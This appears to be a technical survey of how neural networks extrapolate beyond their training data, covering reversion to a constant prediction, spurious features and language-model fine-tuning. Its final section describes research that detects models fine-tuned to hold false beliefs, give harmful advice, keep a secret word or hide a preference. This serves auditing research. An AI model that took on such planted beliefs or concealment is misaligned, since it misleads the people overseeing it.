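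## How a trained network represents inputs far from its training data

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a neural network's predictions tend towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is often close to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single output that would minimise the average training loss if the network ignored its input.

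The optimal constant solution (OCS) is the single output that would minimize the average training loss if the network gave the same output for every input, so it depends on the loss function. Under cross-entropy, it is the proportion of each label in the training set. If 80% of the training pictures show cats, the OCS is "80% cat" for every picture. Under squared error, it is the average training target. Under Gaussian negative log-likelihood, where the network outputs a mean and a variance, it is the mean and variance of the training targets.

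### The evidence for reversion

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets using these three losses. They used convolutional networks for images and DistilBERT, a small transformer, for Amazon reviews. The shifts were either natural, such as from photographs to sketches, or artificial, such as added blur or noise.

A second, simple classifier, trained to distinguish each test set's examples from the training data, measured how unfamiliar that test set was. The OOD score is the average probability this classifier gives to the correct label on the test examples. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish the two sets, and a score of 1 means it separates them perfectly. Predictions were generally closer to the OCS on test sets with higher scores, across the three losses and both kinds of network.

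For a classifier trained on equally common categories, moving towards the OCS is the same as becoming less confident on average. This could happen because all the scores shrink towards zero. Results with the Gaussian loss rule out that explanation, because the predicted spread grew as the inputs became less familiar, whereas shrinking outputs would have made it smaller.

These are averages over whole test sets, so a network can revert on average and still be confidently wrong about some inputs. The Amazon result is also weaker than it looks, because the unfamiliar test set contained only misclassified reviews. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection probably moved the average towards the OCS by itself.

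The training loss determines the prediction a network approaches on inputs far from its training data, and this can be useful. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the right category, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common categories, the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single prediction that minimizes the training loss when the input is ignored, is a reward of −3.5 for every category and 0 for abstaining. As noise was added to the images, the network's predictions approached these values, so abstaining had the highest predicted reward more and more often. An ordinary classifier instead spreads its probability across the categories and never abstains.

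### Why the signal shrinks

The proposed mechanism has four steps.

1. Training strengthens each layer's weights along a few useful directions, and the activations of training inputs lie mostly along those directions.
2. The activations of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside them, so the layer responds more weakly.
3. The loss of signal accumulates over the layers. If each of four layers passes on 60% as much as it would for a training input, 13% is left.
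4. The biases are the same for every input, so they increasingly determine the output. Together they produce something close to the OCS.

A single layer is enough to show most of this. Suppose the last layer of a classifier receives two activations, h = (h₁, h₂), and its scores for "cat" and "dog" are

cat = h₁ + h₂ + 1.39 and dog = −h₁ − h₂.

The weight matrix has rank one, so it responds to only one direction, here (1, 1). When the activations contribute nothing, the bias of 1.39 gives "cat" a probability of 80%, which matches the share of training pictures that we assume show cats.

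| Activations | Length | Contribution to the two scores | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), a training cat | 1.41 | (2, −2) | 99.5% |
| (−1, −1), a training dog | 1.41 | (−2, 2) | 7% |
| (0.2, −1.4), unfamiliar | 1.41 | (−1.2, 1.2) | 27% |
| (1, −1), unfamiliar | 1.41 | (0, 0) | 80% |
| (2, −14), unfamiliar | 14.1 | (−12, 12) | almost 0% |

The first four activation vectors have the same length, so they differ only in direction. As the direction turns away from (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the prediction moves towards 80%.

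Kang and colleagues measured three quantities in a small network for handwritten digits and a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 as they rotated the digits and added noise to the photographs. The first, the squared length of the activations after multiplication by a layer's weights, relative to training inputs, fell steadily in the later layers as the shift grew. The second, the share of an activation vector's squared length that lies along the weight matrix's strongest input directions, also fell. In the example, both quantities are 36% for (0.2, −1.4). The third was the output the biases produced alone when the signal entering a late layer was set to zero, and it closely matched the OCS. The same trends appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and other renditions.

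It is not obvious why the biases should encode the optimal constant solution (OCS). Under cross-entropy, the gradient for the last layer's bias is the average error, so the bias stops changing once the average prediction matches the label frequencies. But this condition applies to predictions on training inputs and does not determine the output when the signal is zero.

A fine-tuned network's relevant training data include its pretraining data. During fine-tuning, a linear layer keeps any strong response it learned in pretraining that lies outside the span of the fine-tuning data. A CLIP network fine-tuned on sketches could therefore still respond strongly to photographs.

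### What the theorems prove

Kang and colleagues also analysed the mechanism mathematically for a narrower set of networks, namely deep ReLU networks without biases, trained by gradient flow to separate two classes under an exponential loss. All inputs have a length of at most 1.

Earlier work shows that the direction of the weights under such training converges to a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that classify every training example by a set margin. The new analysis assumes that training finds the actual minimum. To reach the margin, the layers' largest stretching factors must multiply to at least 1, and stretching in any other direction makes the weights larger. In a sufficiently deep and wide network, every weight matrix is therefore close to rank one.

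Two results follow. On training-like inputs, the average length of the features at every layer stays above a positive bound, given enough data. On unfamiliar inputs, suppose the features at some layer have an average component of at most ε along that layer's strong direction. The average size of the output is then at most about

C₀ × (ε + C^(−1/L) × √((L + 1)/L)),

where L is the number of layers and C₀ and C are constants.

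As the network gets deeper, the second term of this bound approaches 1, so the bound does not force the output to be small even when ε is zero. An intermediate step in the proof contains a tighter expression, √(C^(2/L) × (L + 1)/L − 1), which goes to zero only about as fast as 1/√L, so going from 10 layers to 100 would shrink it roughly threefold. The theorem also assumes that unfamiliar features miss the strong direction. Kang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and support it with measurements.

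A final result covers a network with one bias added at the output. This bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. If both classes are equally common among those examples, the bias is zero, which is the optimal constant solution (OCS) for balanced data. For unbalanced data, the result gives at most the sign of the bias, not its size.

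### Unfamiliar inputs that keep their signal

Reversion fails when an unfamiliar input lines up with the strong directions, whether by chance or by design. Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. The altered digits had a higher OOD score than ordinary ones, but they produced larger activations at every layer and predictions further from the OCS.

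The second exception, which was accidental, involved a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. It reverted to the OCS when the researchers blurred the images, but impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, increased its activations and the predicted age. The researchers suspect that the network used uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the network's output depends less on how unfamiliar an image is than on whether the change resembles something the network responds to.

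### Far in direction and far in length

An older result seems to contradict this. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU classifier arbitrarily confident in one class.

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there each score changes at a constant rate. The lead of the class whose score has the highest rate then grows without limit, so its probability approaches 100%. The only condition is that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in any region.

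This argument does not depend on how the network was trained, so it also applies to networks with random weights. Temperature scaling does not help, because dividing the scores by a fixed number only makes the same effect occur farther from the training data.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the slope of a network's output along a ray from the origin approaches its final value with an error proportional to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error in the kernel regime. The rate comes from the distances at which individual neurons switch on or off. For example, a neuron whose input along the ray is 0.5t − 2 is off until t = 4 and linear afterwards. Neurons whose weights are almost perpendicular to the ray take longer to settle, and in a wide random network the share that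 has not settled by distance t is about proportional to 1/t.

In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They could extrapolate linear functions, but only if the training inputs covered all directions. A linear model with d input coordinates can learn a linear function from d well-chosen examples. Xu and colleagues prove that 2d examples, made up of d perpendicular inputs and their negatives, are enough for the ReLU network. The negatives matter because a neuron that has no bias and is active on an input is inactive on its negative, so training on one side does little to determine the network's predictions on the other.

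Growing confidence and reversion to the OCS are compatible because they concern different ways of being far from the training data. Hein and colleagues keep an input's direction and increase its length. Kang and colleagues mostly tested shifts that change what an image contains, within a limited range of pixel values. The earlier table shows both effects. Rotating the activations from (−1, −1) to (0.2, −1.4) raises the probability of "cat" from 7% towards the OCS of 80%, and multiplying the rotated vector by ten lowers that probability to almost zero.

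Both effects also occur in the networks covered by the reversion theorem. Multiplying the input to a ReLU network without biases by ten also multiplies its output by ten, so scaling up an unfamiliar input can make its weak signal arbitrarily strong. The theorem excludes this by limiting inputs to a length of 1.

Images have a similar limit. If an image's brightest pixel is at half the maximum, we can double the image's brightness but not increase it a hundredfold. Hein and colleagues say that because of this limit, their theorem does not directly apply to images, though they note that networks still make high-confidence predictions on unfamiliar images. The theorem is more relevant to inputs without a natural ceiling, such as sums of money or physical measurements.

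An activation function that levels off on both sides, such as tanh, prevents this growth, but smoothness alone does not. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, report that the outputs of a trained network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, diverged from the target in both directions. GELU is flat on one side and nearly linear on the other, but the result is plausible because a network contains neurons with weights of both signs, so some are in their linear range in either direction.

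Layer normalisation can stop a network's outputs from growing without limit far from the training data, at least in theory. It subtracts the average of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the result. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that an infinitely wide network with one such layer has a bounded expected output on every input after gradient training. Without such a layer, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. When they fitted small networks to simple curves, the network without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it soon levelled off.

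The guarantee holds only for networks trained by gradient descent, since Ziomek and colleagues show that one can choose weights that fit the training data perfectly and still give unbounded outputs, even with layer normalisation. Their bound also grows in proportion to the number of training examples, so for a large dataset it probably permits outputs far beyond any target. Showing that outputs are bounded is much weaker than showing that they are close to the OCS.

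Layer normalisation doesn't necessarily prevent reversion. It fixes the length of the activation vector, but the vector can still point away from the directions the next layer amplifies most. Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks with layer normalisation, batch normalisation and no normalisation.

### Neural collapse and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

If unfamiliar inputs produce weak or misaligned features, a detector can look for such features. Much recent work on such detectors starts from neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues long after a classifier fits its data. *BootOOD* (2025) describes it as a pattern in which each category's features converge to their average, the averages spread out evenly around their common centre, and the head's weights line up with these averages.

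With ten categories, the centred category averages span only nine directions. In a network with 512 features, a random vector has on average less than 2% of its squared length along those nine directions, so features that training has not organised should be easy to recognise. Features of unfamiliar images are not random and usually overlap more with those directions.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes the NeCo score, which uses this geometry, as the length of a feature vector's projection onto the main directions of the training features, divided by the vector's full length. This is nearly the same as the second measurement in the reversion experiments, applied to one image at a time. *BootOOD* instead separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs by feature length alone, and *Beyond the Class Subspace*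 (2026) describes a detector that combines length with alignment to the predicted category's weights.

Researchers disagree about whether more neural collapse makes out-of-distribution inputs easier to detect. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that more collapse improves detection but makes the features less useful on new data. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that detection got worse with a penalty that pulls each category's features together. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse causes some detectors to miss inputs with unusual but simple geometric structure.

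The rank-one example suggests how both could be right. Before the weight matrix, (1, −1) and (0.2, −1.4) point in clearly unfamiliar directions. After it, every contribution to the scores lies on the line through (1, −1), so a detector can use only its length to recognize unfamiliar inputs. Moderate collapse may help a detector by confining familiar features to a few directions, while extreme collapse would force unfamiliar features into those same directions. If this is correct, a detector should do better when it also uses earlier layers, and *Don't Collapse Your Features* did get better detection by using features from several depths.

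### Transformers and language models

Attention can also lead to a constant prediction. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses tabular foundation models, which are transformers that take a table of labelled examples and predict the label of a new row. It proves that all sufficiently unfamiliar rows get the same prediction if attention weighs the labelled examples almost equally for such rows. This result follows largely from the assumption, because an equally weighted average of the examples cannot depend on the new row. The proof does not show that the shared prediction is the OCS.

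For large language models, the evidence on feature size is indirect. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, measured how concentrated the last hidden state is, mainly as the share of its squared length in its largest 5% or 10% of entries. In Qwen2.5-7B, this share rose as mathematics problems got harder. It also rose in smaller Qwen models when the researchers added wrong answer options or gave the models a passage that contradicted what they had learned.

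The share of the squared length held by the top 5% of entries stays the same if the whole vector doubles, so the results don't show whether the features get shorter. Hard questions also aren't necessarily unfamiliar. For a more direct test, the researchers trained transformers from scratch on invented facts. In the largest, with 1.34 billion weights, accuracy fell from 81% on memorised facts to 38% on unfamiliar combinations of rules, but the top 5% share rose only from 29.6% to 30.1%. Smaller models showed no clear trend.

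Predictions give stronger evidence, but for a modified version of the hypothesis. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to answer questions. They called a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model did badly on it when given a few worked examples. They expected the fine-tuned model to respond to such questions with the best constant answer for the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples alone, which can differ from the optimal constant solution (OCS) for the whole dataset.

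To separate the two, they spread the answers to the familiar multiple-choice examples evenly over A, B, C and D, but made the answers to the unfamiliar ones half B and half C. If half the examples were unfamiliar, the OCS for the whole set would be 37.5% each for B and C and 12.5% each for A and D. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions instead approached 50% B and 50% C. When another model's unfamiliar examples had evenly spread answers, its predictions approached 25% for each letter.

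A second experiment used short trivia questions. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar fine-tuning examples with "I don't know", the model gave that response more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels to examples regardless of familiarity, its responses did not vary in this way.

These results do not fit a mechanism in which the signal merely fades and the biases take over. To respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar questions, the model must have features that distinguish them, and fine-tuning can attach any response to those features. In reinforcement learning, the fallback response also depended on the reward. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when the reward was 2 for a correct answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or abstaining, but it abstained when abstaining carried no penalty.

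## Features that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere

An input can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar features in a new way. If the training photographs include both cows and beaches, but every cow stands on grass, then a photograph of a cow on a beach is new only because it combines the two. The network may respond strongly to both the cow and the sand, but the training data doesn't establish which of them should determine the label.

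Researchers call the feature that determines the label the core feature, and one that merely accompanies it in the training data a spurious feature. "Shortcut" means nearly the same as "spurious", but puts more emphasis on how easily a model learns the feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) states that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut, and argues that a feature counts as one only by comparison with another feature.

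### Two copies of the same information

Suppose a linear model receives two features, A and B, and has to output a number z. In the training data, A always equals z and B always equals 3z. Any weights a and b with a + 3b = 1 then fit perfectly, but they give different outputs if B reverses its sign on new inputs:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Output in training | Output when B = −3z |
|---|---|---|---|
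| 1 | 0 | z | z |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | z | −0.8z |
| 0 | 0.33 | z | −z |

Gradient descent from zero reaches the minimum-norm solution in the second row. Each step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so b always grows three times as fast as a. After training, B supplies 0.3 × 3z = 0.9z, or 90% of the output, although A predicts the target equally well. B's larger scale both makes its weight grow faster and increases the value that the weight multiplies. If B were ten times as large as A, it would supply 99% of the output.

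A feature's area in an image has the same effect as its scale. If z appears in one pixel of the core feature and nine pixels of the background, each pixel gets a weight of 0.1, so the background again supplies 90% of the output.

More data of the same kind or a different loss function would not help, because training on any loss computed from the output changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to 3. Changing the starting weights does affect the output after the reversal. From a = 0.5 and b = 0, training ends at a = 0.55 and b = 0.15, and that output is 0.1z instead of −0.8z.

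The outcome changes if A and B sometimes disagree in training. Let z have a variance of 1, and let B be 3 × (z + noise), where the noise has a variance of 0.1. The best weights are now 1 and 0, and gradient flow reaches them eventually:

| Training time | Weight on A | Weight on B | Output when B = −3z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.26 | −0.61z |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.18 | −0.16z |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97z |

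At time 1, the model already accounts for 94% of the variance in the target, so someone watching the training loss might well stop there. The remaining error lies along a direction in which the data vary little, and training reduces error slowly along such directions.

### Predictivity and availability

A linear model, then, comes to rely on the more predictive feature if training lasts long enough. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested whether this also holds for non-linear networks. They distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it).

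They generated data from two hidden numbers, a core feature whose sign matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut whose sign matched it less often. They wrote each number into a 100-dimensional input along its own random direction, scaling the shortcut by up to about 64 times as much as the core feature. After training the network on 3,200 examples, they tested it on a grid of new combinations of the two numbers to see whether its outputs followed the shortcut or the core feature. Some use of the shortcut is statistically justified, so they subtracted the best possible classifier's reliance on it from the network's. The difference, called the shortcut bias, ranges from −1 to 1.

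With enough amplification, networks preferred the less predictive shortcut. The bias grew with depth and was larger in networks with ReLU or tanh units than in otherwise identical linear networks. As the nine-pixel example suggests, a ResNet-18 classifying pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square favoured the larger shape, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better.

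Hermann and colleagues also prove that very wide linear networks have no availability bias while ReLU networks do. This is compatible with the example in which B supplies 90% of the output, because their proof measures how much the shape of the learned function changes when a feature is rescaled. In their setting, a linear network can learn only one shape, so the measure is zero for both features whatever their sizes. When the features are equally predictive and have scales of 1 and 3, the linear function in their proof still takes 90% of its output from the larger one. The experiments are better evidence that linear networks cope well. The networks probably did so because the two features disagreed often enough in the data.

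Under the paper's formula for ReLU networks, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time outweighs a core feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut's scale is about 1.24 times the core feature's. The proof assumes very little noise and approximates the kernel, so the exact threshold is not reliable.

The researchers then altered more natural pictures from Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background usually matches the bird. When the researchers made the background smaller or removed its colour, networks more accurately classified birds on backgrounds that didn't match. Availability therefore affects which feature a network uses even when the labels stay the same.

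### Simple features first

Simplicity, like scale, can make a feature more available. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as accurately as possible using that feature. If all positive examples have a value above 0.1 and all negative ones a value below −0.1, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands, or slabs, along the axis, the boundary needs four pieces.

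The first datasets had 50 coordinates, one simple and 49 with slabs, and each coordinate predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling a coordinate's values between examples tested whether a trained network used it. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others at once had no effect on its accuracy or confidence. This tendency to rely on the simplest available feature is called simplicity bias.

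The bias remained when the simple feature was less accurate. In another dataset, the simple coordinate could give at most 95% accuracy, while the others, now with seven slabs, still gave 100%. Small networks reached 94% to 95% on test data and did not use the slabs. Their training accuracy was 98% or higher, so they apparently memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a feature that explained them. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate, the networks learned the slabs from the same number of examples.

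Image networks also relied on the simpler feature. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four large networks classified these pairs perfectly from the digit alone, and replacing the vehicle did not change their accuracy. One of the architectures distinguished the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on only the photographs. The pairing of digits and vehicles is artificial, though. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, say researchers rely on such semi-synthetic data because there is no general definition of a feature.

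A theorem by Shah and colleagues suggests how the preference starts. It covers a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple coordinate and one three-slab coordinate, where one class sits at 0 and the other at −1 or 1. If −1 and 1 are equally common, the average product of the slab coordinate and the label is zero, so a linear model would get no signal from it. The simple coordinate gives a consistent signal from the first step. After a few large steps, its weights are larger than the slab coordinate's by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of input coordinates, and test error is already close to zero.

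### How one feature starves another

A feature that is quick to learn weakens the gradient that slower features need to catch up. Under cross-entropy with two classes, an example's gradient is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. This probability starts at 50%. Once a quick feature has raised the right class's score to 5 above the wrong class's, the probability is 0.67%, and every other feature in that example receives a signal about 75 times weaker than at the start.

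*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a theory of it in the kernel regime, treating the main directions of the tangent kernel as features. The network learns these features independently with squared error, but they interact with cross-entropy and weight decay. In that setting, they prove for two weakly coupled features that strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

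Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises the squared output score instead of the squared weights. At very high confidence, the penalty grows by more than the rest of the loss falls, so the network cannot keep lowering its total loss by strengthening one feature. They tested it on Colored MNIST, where the task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images.

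| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 68.4% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy on grey images | 73.0% |

Both colour-trained networks had learned to use colour. On coloured images without digits, each was right only 9.4% of the time, because it used the colour to predict the label and the colour usually indicated the wrong one. But the network trained with spectral decoupling was much less confident in its predictions from colour, so when a digit was present, the digit's shape could override the colour.

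A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time, while colour predicts it about 85% of the time in training. An ordinary network that follows colour is therefore using the feature that better predicts the training labels, and starvation is not needed to explain this. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose their settings using the test data, which they say the benchmark requires for every method. If two features never disagree in training, a penalty on the output cannot favour the right one, as the example with A and B shows.

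### Whether the core features are missing

Starvation and simplicity bias could leave a network without the core feature, or with a core feature that the head barely uses. The shuffling experiments measure only the output, so they cannot distinguish these cases.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, looked for the core feature inside the network. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds and tested it on ordinary pictures and on the same birds against plain grey. Accuracy here is for the worst group, meaning the combination of bird and background on which the network does worst:

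| Background matches bird in training | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds could recognise the birds once the background was removed. The researchers then kept the feature extractor unchanged and replaced the head with one trained on a small held-out set in which all groups were equally common.

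| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head | Average, original head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type (Waterbirds) | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Sentence relations (MultiNLI) | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

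The last two rows come from BERT and show that the effect also occurs in text, though it is smaller. Average accuracy fell because it reflects the training mix, in which the spurious feature usually helps. The results suggest that these networks had largely learned the core feature, but the head gave it too little weight.

The balanced examples are essential because they supply the information that the original training data lacked. Someone has to know the spurious feature and label it. Kirichenko and colleagues describe later work by Qiu and colleagues that avoids group labels by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss, but that method still needs some examples in which the features disagree.

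### Where a new head is not enough

Retraining the head fails when the features contain too little information for the task. In images that stacked a digit and a vehicle, a new head could identify the vehicle almost as well as possible if the digit had matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images. If the digit had matched in every training image, the new head did only about as well as a head on a network trained only on digits, which reached 61.4%. Shah and colleagues' finding stands, but they had tested only this extreme case. When both halves of the image were handwritten digits, a new head recovered the harder half with 99% accuracy even after training with a 100% match.

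The loss can also be gradual. In a five-class version of Colored MNIST, training a new head raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6% when colour had matched the label 95% of the time in the original training data, and from 0% to 77.3% when it had always matched. A network trained without any such correlation reached 94.5%.

Pretraining contributed much of the success on Waterbirds. The new head reached 53.9% without pretraining and 88.7% with ImageNet features and no fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on Waterbirds added only four points to a feature the network already had. On CelebA, which has far more images, the new head reached 85.0% without pretraining, so the network must have learned the core feature despite the spurious one.

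Some preferences are also encoded in layers before the head. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, and a standard ResNet-50 followed shape in only 21.4% of such images. Training only a new head on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

### Fine-tuning and the choice between features

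If a pretrained network already has the core feature, fine-tuning can still shift the balance towards the spurious one. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, measured this with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They paired each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories with a digit. For the test they replaced the CIFAR-10 photographs with ones from STL and chose the digits at random, so only the photograph could give the answer:

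| Method | Digit matches in 95% of training images | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| LP-FT | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |
| Training from scratch | 18.2% | 12.0% | 10.6% |

The fine-tuned networks scored about 98% or more on STL photographs when the digits still matched, so the problem was the new pairing rather than the new photographs. This differs from feature distortion, though both kinds of harm can occur in the same run.

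In the last column, the photograph and the digit match perfectly, so nothing in the training data favours the photograph, yet a linear probe still used it most of the time. A plausible explanation is that ImageNet pretraining had made objects more available than digits in the frozen features. In the linear example, the larger feature gets most of the weight whether or not it is the right one, and here pretraining had probably enlarged the right one. Fine-tuning removes this advantage by letting the digit's features grow too.

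LP-FT did best at 95%, where the mismatched examples could correct the features while a well-chosen head limited the damage. At 99% and 100%, its fine-tuning stage lowered accuracy slightly. Trivedi and colleagues warn that if the probe relies on a simple feature and reaches a low loss, little gradient remains for learning the complex ones, as in gradient starvation.

They therefore made the probing stage harder. One version adds small perturbations to the frozen features, chosen to change the prediction as much as possible, and penalises the head for responding to them. Versions of LP-FT with harder probing improved accuracy on the paired images by at least two points when the digits were random. On ordinary shifts, the perturbation version raised OOD accuracy from 86.8% to 89.0% after training on CIFAR-10, but changed it by no more than 0.2 points on DomainNet and Living-17.

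## How narrow fine-tuning shifts language models on unrelated text

Researchers sometimes fine-tune a language model on thousands of documents about a single subject, such as invented rules for baking cakes. This training also shifts the model's activations on unrelated text, such as a football report, and one can often identify the subject of the training from the direction of the shift. One might expect little change on such text, because in the linear theory training changes a text's features only as far as the text overlaps with the training documents.

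Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied how narrow fine-tuning shifts language models on unrelated text. They used 33 models fine-tuned from seven original models, which had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights.

| Fine-tuning data | Intended effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents that treat a false claim as true | belief in the claim | 20 |
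| Bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports | harmful behaviour beyond that topic | 6 |
| A guessing game with a secret word | giving hints without naming the word | 6 |
| Number sequences from a model told to love cats | a preference for cats | 1 |

### Reading the shift

Minder and colleagues ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 samples of general text. For each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over the samples. Averaging largely cancels the differences that vary from text to text, leaving one vector per position that describes the shift common to the samples.

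A method called Patchscope was used to turn each vector into words. It gives the model a prompt in which each token is followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, replaces the activation at the last token with a multiple of the vector, and records which tokens the model predicts next. For the cat model, an arrow and a line break came first, but "cat" ranked fifth, "tiger" ninth and "kitty" tenth. For a model trained on risky financial advice, "stocks" came first. A second language model judged how many of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. The relevant share ranged from 20% to 80% across groups of models, though these figures come from the most revealing of the five positions.

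They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations at every position as it wrote. When they asked the cat model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". Steered text generally resembled the fine-tuning data closely. Because the steered model was already fine-tuned, the test exaggerates a tendency the model already has and does not show that the vector alone would produce it.

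Finally, they gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. The agent could ask both models a limited number of questions. A grader scored the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject and higher scores required details.

| Information available to the agent | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
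|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

For ten models, Minder and colleagues also tried a harder comparison, replacing the original chat model with the version from before chat training, so the difference included everything that chat training had changed. The agent did about as well as before. Chat training alone left little or no readable trace, so the effect seems to depend on the narrowness of the data.

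Later work finds similar traces with other methods. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) computes how a small shift at the chosen layer would change the model's final activations, then decodes that change into words. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' output scores and recovers words such as "kitten" and "furry" from the cat model, which was trained only on numbers.

### A shift that helps on one subject and hurts on others

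Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by making baking words more likely in all text, whatever the topic, because the training data contain no text on which this would raise the loss.

They tested this by undoing the shift. Let d be the average activation difference, scaled to length 1. They replaced each fine-tuned activation h with

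h − [(h − h₀)·d] d,

where h₀ is the original model's activation on the same text. This restores the original value along d and leaves every other direction as fine-tuning made it.

Undoing the shift raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, so the shift had been useful there. It lowered the loss on general text in a Qwen3 model and a Llama 3.2 model, so the shift had been harmful there. In the Gemma 3 model, the loss on general text rose slightly, about as much as when the researchers restored unrelated directions. They argue that fine-tuning had changed this model so much that mixing old and new activations disrupted it in any direction. That is plausible, but it leaves only two models with clean evidence of harm, both trained on invented documents.

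### Why the shift could be the same everywhere

After a constant shift, unlike after feature distortion, one head can still work for every input. If every feature vector moves by the same vector c, the distances between them do not change. Centred kernel alignment between old and new features stays at 1, and a retrained linear probe is as accurate as before. Changing the head's bias would cancel the shift exactly, but fine-tuning on baking documents does not favour that change, because the shift lowers the loss on those documents.

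The rule for a single layer predicts such a shift if all activations share a common component. Suppose that the activation entering a layer is m + r, where m is the same for every text and r varies. Suppose also that r is perpendicular to m, and that the r of one text is perpendicular to the r of an unrelated one. A gradient step with error signal δ then changes the layer's output by

- −η(‖m‖² + ‖r‖²)δ on the training text itself, and
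- −η‖m‖²δ on every unrelated text.

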